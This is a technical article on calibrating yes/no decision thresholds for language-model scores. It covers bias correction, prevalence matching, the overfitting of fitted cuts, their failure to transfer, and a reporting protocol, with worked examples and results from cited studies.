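| COMPS | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| COMPS | Instruct | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| EWoK | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 | 30.5 | 1.8 |
| EWoK | Instruct | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 12.2 | 1.8 |

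On bAbI, the base model ranked the items well, but its threshold was badly placed. It gave the same answer 91% of the time on a balanced test, which limited its accuracy to at most 59%, and it scored 59%. Virtually all its mistakes were therefore in the same direction, and moving the threshold raised accuracy to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned model had almost no lean on COMPS, so there was little to correct.

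RBCorr did not always do best. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 5.4 for RBCorr. On the MMLU questions, however, contextual calibration lowered that model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, while RBCorr changed it by less than one point. The comparison with batch calibration is less informative because all the test sets were balanced. On a balanced test set, the batch mean and the RBCorr mean estimate the same constant, so we can't tell from these results how much balancing the calibration set helps.

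### Reusing a correction elsewhere

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether an estimate of c can be reused when only the dataset, the model or the prompt changes. Each transfer stayed within the same model family and question type, and the calibration sets had 500 items. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by a correction estimated on the target itself.

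| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.06 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | −0.02 points |

The success criterion is strict, and it is not very informative where the target's own correction barely helped, as with the instruction-tuned Llama on COMPS. But the results are also poor when averaged over all pairs, with corrections from another model or prompt slightly increasing the average bias.

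*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025), an earlier study, gives a more extreme example. Bhatt and Ivanova tried a "generic" correction on 16 models. They measured the log-odds of "yes" given only the marker that begins a text, and subtracted the result from every score. They compared this with a "specific" correction, which used the mean over other questions from the same balanced dataset. In the table, a change of −100% means the correction removed the average lean exactly, and a larger drop means it reversed the lean.

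| Dataset | Prompt | Lean, generic | Accuracy, generic | Lean, specific | Accuracy, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS | Question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| EWoK | Question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| COMPS | With examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| EWoK | With examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The generic correction overshot in three of the four settings and lowered accuracy in all three. On EWoK with examples, the reversed lean was slightly larger than the original. A model's preference between the bare words "yes" and "no" is therefore a poor guide to its lean on actual questions.

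### When most of the correct answers are "yes"

Batch calibration assumes that the model is undecided about a question when its score is average for the batch. If the correct answer to most of the questions is "yes", the average is high even for a model without any lean, so the method subtracts some of the real evidence for "yes" along with any lean.

With 90% yes-items, the invented model's mean log-odds are 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A cut at 2.8 is only 0.2 standard deviations below the average yes-item, so the true-positive rate is 57.9%. The true-negative rate is 96.4%, but it applies to only a tenth of the questions. Accuracy falls from 91.5% to 61.8%.

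| Yes-items in the test | Batch cut (s) | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, batch cut | Accuracy, RBCorr cut (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 24.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 57.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 91.5% | 61.8% | 84.1% |

Even the RBCorr cut lowers plain accuracy on the test with 90% yes-items, because the original lean suited that test. But balanced accuracy rises from 57.9% without a correction to 77.2% with the batch cut and 84.1% with the RBCorr cut. Batch calibration still makes the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart in this example, but the model then answers "yes" to about 52% of the questions, when the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of them.

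### Matching a known prevalence

An evaluator who knows the prevalence, for example from a benchmark's documentation, can do better by setting the cut so that the yes-rate matches it. With prevalence π and M test items, the evaluator sorts the items by log-odds and labels the top π × M "yes". When 90% of the items are yes-items, this puts the invented model's cut at 1.28 and gives an accuracy of 92.2%.

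*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of classes. It assigns the required number of items to each class in the way that best fits the model's probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as sorting by log-odds. The paper presents a proof that the method makes the best possible predictions if it has the true shares and the model's probabilities were calibrated for some other mix of classes. However, the proof uses the shares that the best classifier would predict, which differ from the true shares when the classes overlap. For the invented model, the most accurate cut is 0.90, which labels 94% of the items "yes" and gets 93.0% right. Matching the true share of 90% is slightly less accurate.

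Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, match the average corrected probability to the prevalence instead of matching the share of "yes" labels. They choose c so that

the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(s − c)) over the test items = π.

Matching average probabilities also puts the invented model's cut at 2 on a balanced test. With 90% yes-items, however, the average yes-score is already 0.91, so the method moves the cut only to about 0.1. The model still labels 98% of the items "yes", with 91.7% accuracy. Matching is reliable only if the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated apart from the lean, while sorting uses only their order.

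Liusie and colleagues tested their method on the FlanT5 large model with six prompts and 25 pairs of answer words per task, assuming that both answers were equally common. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of reviews and on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. The last row shows accuracy with the best possible threshold, found using the test labels.

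| Method | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.4% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 65.4% |
| Empty input | 92.1% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 77.4% |
| Prevalence matching | 93.1% | 90.9% | 96.0% | 79.1% |
| Best threshold | 93.5% | 91.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% |

On the reviews, matching came within half a point of the best threshold without using any labels. On QQP, the gap was 3.2 points. A wrong assumption about the shares could produce such a gap.

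Giving a method the true prevalence can also make a weak model look good. Shin and colleagues gave their method the true class shares and raised the accuracy of a BERT text classifier from 74.0% to 91.7% on Amazon reviews and from 48.4% to 81.4% on CivilComments, a set of online comments. But their class counts imply that 95.1% of the reviews and 89.2% of the comments belonged to the larger class. Assigning labels at random in those proportions would give accuracies of 90.7% and 80.7%, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing the shares. On a third dataset, about gender, random labels would give 75.6% and the method reached 91.9%, so the classifier did contribute there.

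A wrong prevalence limits accuracy however good the model is. If the yes-rate differs from the true prevalence by 40 percentage points, at least 40% of the labels must be wrong. The invented model shows the effect on a test with 90% yes-items:

| Assumed prevalence | Cut (s) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.87 | 59.4% |
| 80% | 1.88 | 86.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 0.73 | 92.9% |

Assuming that 80% of items are yes-items is already worse than leaving the model uncorrected, at 91.5%. Slightly overestimating the share does no harm here, because extra "yes" labels are usually correct when most items are yes-items. On a balanced test, assuming 60% would lose only 2 points.

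Shin and colleagues ran a similar simulation with two bell curves, also two standard deviations apart. They trained a classifier on one mix of classes and tested it on others. When they used the true share of each class, their correction worked however much the mix changed. Accuracy fell as they added error to the shares, but the correction still beat the original classifier when the mix had changed a lot. When the mix has changed only a little, a poor estimate of the shares can reduce accuracy more than the lean it is meant to correct.

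Estimating the prevalence from a few labels is also hard. Shin and colleagues tested the method on 17 image datasets with CLIP, an image classifier. With the true class shares, it raised accuracy on all 17. When they estimated the shares from ten labelled examples per class, accuracy fell below the uncorrected level on 13. Many of those datasets had a hundred classes or more, which makes the shares much harder to estimate than a single prevalence. On CivilComments, which has only two classes, the estimated shares still raised accuracy, but only to 55.8%, compared with 81.4% with the true shares.

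## How fitted thresholds overfit and fail to transfer

A threshold fitted on a calibration set is usually more accurate there than on new items, because it partly fits chance patterns in that set. Statisticians call this difference optimism. It is small for a single threshold and a few hundred items, but it grows when the evaluator also searches over prompts, token sets or separate thresholds for each dataset. Even a well-fitted threshold can stop working when the model, the prompt or the data change.

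### How meaningless scores can beat 50%

Suppose a model's scores have nothing to do with the questions. On a balanced test, any threshold chosen in advance gets 50% right on average. Now take one yes-item and one no-item, and choose the threshold after seeing their scores. Half the time the yes-item has the higher score, and a threshold between the two scores labels both items correctly. The rest of the time, no threshold gets more than one right. The best threshold therefore averages 75% on these two items but only 50% on new ones.

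With more items, start with the cut below every score, so that all the labels are "yes" and half of them are correct. Raising the cut past a no-item adds one correct label, and raising it past a yes-item removes one. Because the scores are random, the number of correct labels wanders up and down until the cut is above every score and half the labels are correct again. The evaluator keeps the highest point along the way. For n = 2m items, half of them yes-items, the average accuracy at that point is

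1/2 + (4^m / C(2m, m) − 1) / (4m),

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of 2m.

| Items (n) | Average accuracy of the best cut | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 55.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 50% |

The highest point grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so it shrinks as a share of the total. Halving the optimism takes about four times as many items. The optimism is larger if the evaluator also considers the reverse rule, in which low scores mean "yes", and the average for 100 items is then 58.2%.

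The AUROC does not have this upward bias, because computing it does not require choosing a threshold. For scores unrelated to the correct answers, it averages 0.5 at every sample size, although its standard error is about 0.06 with 100 items split evenly between yes and no.

### Why a single threshold overfits only mildly

When the scores do contain information, a small error in the threshold lowers accuracy only slightly. The invented model's best threshold is s = 2, where 84.1% of labels are correct. Moving the threshold by 0.25 in either direction lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, moving it by 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 3 points, and moving it by 1 lowers accuracy by about 10.

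The next table gives approximate errors for this model from large-sample theory, assuming a balanced calibration set. The searched cut is the threshold that classifies the calibration items most accurately. The midpoint is halfway between the average scores of the yes-items and the no-items, as in RBCorr.

| Calibration items | Standard deviation of the searched cut | Average accuracy lost on new items | Standard deviation of the midpoint |
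|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.38 | 1.8 points | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.6 points | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.2 points | 0.03 |

The searched cut varies more because its position depends mainly on the few items near it, while the midpoint uses every score. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, also note that searching gives more variable cuts than methods that smooth the data or correctly assume that scores follow bell curves. But wrongly assuming bell curves can be worse than a noisy search. When they simulated skewed data with 500 people, 95% confidence intervals based on that assumption contained the true best cut less than half the time.

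Accuracy measured on the calibration set also overestimates accuracy on new items. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated medical tests whose true-positive and true-negative rates were both 84% at the best threshold, as for the invented model. Choosing the threshold on the same data used to estimate these rates gave estimates of about 90% with 40 people and 86% with 200. An evaluator who chose the invented model's threshold on 40 items would therefore report about 90% accuracy for a threshold that gets about 82% of new items right.

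The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits this error without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Take n independent yes-items from the same source as future ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured true-positive rate is within

sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate at every possible cut at once. The same holds for no-items and the true-negative rate. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 for 100 items and 0.043 for 1,000.

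The guarantee covers every cut, including the one the evaluator picks after looking at the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee for a single cut fixed in advance, gives exactly the same margin, so searching over cuts does not widen it. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors are much smaller. To cover both rates with 95% confidence, the evaluator can use δ = 0.025 for each, which widens the margins slightly to 0.148 and 0.047.

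### Fitted cuts on real medical data

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the optimism of fitted cuts using real answers to a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression, and treated them as the whole population. The population's best cut by Youden's index was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size and found the best cut in each. The table shows how far the average estimates were from the population's rates at a cut of 8, in percentage points.

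| People per sample | True-positive rate, fitted cut | True-negative rate, fitted cut | True-positive rate, cut fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Fixing the cut in advance removed nearly all the bias, so the search had caused it. The bias was in the true-positive rate because depression was rare. A sample of 100 people contained only about ten with depression, so each of them changed the measured rate by about ten points. An evaluator planning a calibration set should therefore count the items in the smaller class. A set of 1,000 items with only 20 yes-items gives a very imprecise estimate of the true-positive rate.

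The cuts varied even more, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Only 45% of the smaller samples gave a cut between 7 and 9, compared with 79% of the larger ones.

In the 100 original studies, the best thresholds ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues got a similar spread by sampling repeatedly from one population, so such differences don't by themselves show that different groups of patients need different thresholds, though researchers often interpret them that way. Similarly, if an evaluator finds different best thresholds on two small benchmarks, the model's lean toward yes or no may differ between them, or the difference may be due to chance.

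The best threshold can vary widely between samples even when the ranking is stable. *Beyond Modified Transudates* (2026) evaluated a blood analyser's index for diagnosing a viral disease in cats. Across 3,000 random resamples of the data, the middle 95% of best thresholds ran from 3.62 to 17.42, while the AUROC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990. On the full data, a threshold of 6.30 gave the same true-positive and true-negative rates as the threshold of 7.54 that the researchers had specified in advance. Many thresholds may give nearly the same labels, so a wide range of best thresholds does not necessarily mean that the labels are unreliable.

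### How many labelled items language models need

An early result with chat models suggests that very few labelled questions can be enough to choose a useful threshold. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions, and counted a question as unanswered if the probability of the model's chosen answer was below a threshold. A threshold chosen on 20 labelled questions worked almost as well as one chosen on half of all the questions. A threshold chosen on ten was still better than none, but the improvement was much smaller.

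In one version of the test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and an unanswered question scored 0. The threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. Falcon 7B's score rose from −112.9 to −2.7, but a model that never answered would have scored 0. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the threshold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.3.

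This was a threshold for declining to answer, so the result may not carry over to yes/no labels, though it is consistent with the small accuracy losses calculated for the invented model. Twenty items are far too few to measure the accuracy of the chosen threshold, since even meaningless scores average 61.7% on a set of that size.

A newer study, *StutterStigma-TR* (Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), shows that the position of the cut can matter little. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh fine-tuned a BERT model to recognise Turkish social media posts that stigmatise stuttering. BERT is much smaller than a chat model, and the classifier outputs class probabilities directly. They trained it 20 times with different random seeds. Each seed also determined which 482 validation posts they used to choose the cut for that run.

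The fitted thresholds averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 0.05, the lowest value allowed, to 0.78. On 1,204 separate test posts, average accuracy was 85.77% with the fitted thresholds and 85.84% with a threshold of 0.5. Macro F1 was 85.17% in both cases. The fitted thresholds missed about six fewer stigmatising posts per run but wrongly flagged about seven more other posts.

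This is probably because few posts had scores in the middle of the range, so moving the threshold changed few labels. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also kept the lowest threshold whenever several tied for the best result, which may partly explain why the average threshold was below 0.5. Their classifier had little bias toward either label to correct, and an evaluator with a similar classifier could use 0.5.

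### Searching over prompts, token sets and datasets

Each additional choice that an evaluator makes by comparing accuracies can raise the best accuracy by chance. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 balanced items, and the scores are unrelated to the correct answers under every prompt. If the errors are independent across prompts, the best combination of prompt and threshold averages 62.7% accuracy on those items, compared with 55.8% for a single prompt with its best threshold. Real prompts tend to produce similar errors, so the increase would usually be smaller.

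The uniform bound also widens, because ln(2K/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) when K prompts are tried. Trying 20 prompts raises the margin for 100 items from 0.136 to 0.183.

Fitting a separate threshold for each dataset also makes results look better than they are. With meaningless scores and ten balanced datasets of 100 items each, the fitted thresholds look 5.8 points better than chance on average. Averaging over the datasets does not cancel this error, because it is always upward. A single threshold fitted to all 1,000 items would look only 1.9 points better than chance.

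Separate cuts are worthwhile when the leans differ enough. If the invented model's best cuts for two equally large groups are 0.5 apart, each group loses only 0.7 points with a shared cut halfway between them. Fitting each cut separately on 100 items would lose about 1 point, so it would not help. If the best cuts are 4 apart, as for the two wordings considered earlier, a shared cut is useless for at least one group.

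Some choices don't require labels, so they don't add this kind of optimism. An evaluator can choose the token set from the first tokens the model produces, and can drop prompts with a low compliance rate before looking at any accuracies.

Liu and Zhao limited the risk of overfitting by separating the prompt search from the test. For each of several ways of asking a model to check an AI agent's memory, they tried nine prompts on one set of conversations, kept the best, and scored it once on other conversations. Every method got the same number of attempts, and tuning narrowed the gaps between them. On the Qwen model, three methods scored 12.8, 28.8 and 37.6 with default prompts, and 46.2, 47.2 and 48.1 with tuned prompts. Someone who tuned only a favoured method could have reported a large advantage that came from the tuning.

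Cross-validation doesn't prevent a threshold from overfitting if the evaluator cross-validates the classifier but not the choice of threshold. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied small models that can answer a maths problem once or take a majority vote over five attempts. They trained a classifier to predict when the vote was worth the extra attempts, and used cross-validation to score 400 problems. They then chose the threshold using those scores and reported results on the same problems.

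Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results mildly optimistic, by an amount they cannot measure without separate data. They add that their selection rule makes the problem worse. They chose the threshold that avoided the most votes while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting, so it is a borderline choice that a little luck was enough to push over the target. The reported accuracies were 98.1% to 98.8% of the always-vote level, but the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were between 76% and 86%. The intervals also treat the threshold as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing it.

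### When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1

A threshold is especially unreliable when few scores lie between the extremes. Suppose 97 of 100 calibration items have log-odds above 20 or below −20. The best threshold then depends on the three items in between. Moving it from −15 to 15 might change one label or none, so the calibration set provides almost no evidence for preferring either value.

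The thresholds near 0 and 1 in the fact-checking study may be overfitted and fail to transfer. To avoid this problem, Liu and Zhao did not fit a threshold for Gemma.

Liu and Zhao also tested how changing the prompt affects such a model. They took valid memories and asked the models to check two or four additional statements, all true. The memory and the evidence stayed the same, so the correct answer was still "yes".

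| Model | Accepted, no additions | Accepted, four additions | Median change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 98.1% | −7.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | 35.5% | −20.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.3% | 2.6% | −45.9 |

Adding two statements to the prompt reduced Gemma's acceptance rate to 12.1%. A drop of 46 in the log-odds can turn a nearly certain "yes" into a nearly certain "no", and a threshold fitted on the original prompt would be useless for the longer one. Qwen's scores also fell, but its labels barely changed, so the acceptance rate alone would not have revealed the shift.

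### When the share of yes-items changes

A threshold can also become unsuitable when the model and the prompt stay the same. A cut at s = 2 gives the invented model the same accuracy at any prevalence, but the cut with the highest accuracy depends on the prevalence π:

s = 2 − ½ × ln(π / (1 − π)).

This gives 0.90 when 90% of the items are yes-items and 3.10 when 10% are. Each of these cuts gets 93.0% right on the mix it suits, but does badly on the opposite mix:

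| Prevalence in the calibration set | Fitted cut (s) | Accuracy at 10% yes-items | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.10 | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 93.0% |

The cut at 0.90 works well when 90% of the items are yes-items because it labels 98% of yes-items correctly. It labels only 46% of no-items correctly, but this hardly matters until no-items become common. An evaluator who expects the mix to change should therefore fit the cut for balanced accuracy. F1 still varies with the mix even when accuracy is stable. At s = 2, it is 0.84 on a balanced test and 0.51 with 10% yes-items, because wrong "yes" labels then outnumber correct ones.

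If the evaluator knows the new prevalence π′ and has already fitted Platt scaling, no new labels are needed. The corrected log-odds that an item is a yes-item are

a × s + b + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π)),

and the most accurate cut is where they equal 0. For the invented model, a is 2 and b is −4 on a balanced calibration set, so a new prevalence of 90% moves the cut to 0.90.

This correction assumes that each class keeps the same distribution of scores and only the proportions change. Other changes in the data move the best threshold in other ways. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* describes simulated patients whose risk of dying changed smoothly with a physiological measurement, with no step. Each group of 1,500 patients still had its own apparently optimal threshold, which closely followed the group's average measurement.

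A new dataset may have higher yes-scores overall, while an item with a given score is as likely to be a yes-item as before. The threshold with the best plain accuracy would then stay at the score where yes-items and no-items are equally likely. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy would move, because it lies where the probability of a yes-item equals the prevalence of yes-items, which would be higher in the new dataset. An evaluator therefore has to know what changed between the datasets to predict which threshold will still work.

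A change of prompt or model is harder to correct by formula. In the RBCorr tests, only about one correction in ten kept most of its benefit after such a change.

### A protocol for fitting and reporting a threshold

With plenty of labelled items, the evaluator can use one part to choose the prompt and threshold and keep another for the final test. With fewer, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. For example, 500 labelled items can be split into five parts of 100. In each round, the evaluator sets a different part aside and uses the other 400 items to choose both the prompt and the threshold. To compare prompts, the evaluator runs a second cross-validation within those 400, fitting each prompt's threshold on some of the items and scoring it on the rest. The evaluator then fits the winning prompt's threshold on all 400 and applies it once to the 100 items set aside.

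After five rounds, every item has been labelled using a threshold that was chosen without it. The rounds may use different thresholds, and even different prompts, so the accuracy measures the whole selection procedure. To choose the threshold and prompt for later use, the evaluator runs the same procedure once more on all 500 items.

The evaluator has to keep related items together when splitting the data into calibration and test sets. Suppose 100 items consist of 20 questions, each in five nearly identical versions with nearly identical scores. Meaningless scores will average about 61.7% accuracy at the best threshold, the same as with 20 items. If the evaluator splits the versions at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the calibration questions, so the test accuracy will be inflated too.

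Liu and Zhao avoided this by fitting Qwen's threshold on all conversations except one, testing it on that one, and repeating the process for each conversation. They limited false positives, which here seem to be rejected valid memories, to 10% of the fitting data. On the held-out conversations, Qwen stayed within that limit, rejecting 9.3% to 9.9% of valid memories. But it also accepted 77% to 85% of unsupported ones, because the threshold could not make up for a poor ranking.

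A full protocol has these steps:

1. Choose the token set from the first tokens the model produces, and record the compliance rate.
2. Split the items by source, such as a document, image or conversation, and keep paraphrases and reversed versions of a question together.
3. Decide on the objective, the candidate prompts and the rule for ties before looking at any accuracies.
4. Choose the prompt and the cut without using the test items, by means of separate sets or nested cross-validation.
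5. Calculate a bootstrap interval for the cut. Draw random samples from the calibration set with replacement, repeat the search in each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the cuts. Thiele and Hirschfeld sample the two classes separately so that neither can be missing. In their simulations with bell curves, such 95% intervals contained the true best cut 90% to 98% of the time. If the items are related, sample whole groups.
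6. Report the true-positive and true-negative rates on the test items at both 0.5 and the fitted cut, along with the AUROC, the prevalence and the number of calibration items in each class. Give the cut in log-odds.
7. Fit the cut again after any change of model version, prompt, chat template or data source, and check it on newly labelled items. If only the prevalence has changed and the evaluator knows the new value, adjusting the cut by formula may be enough.
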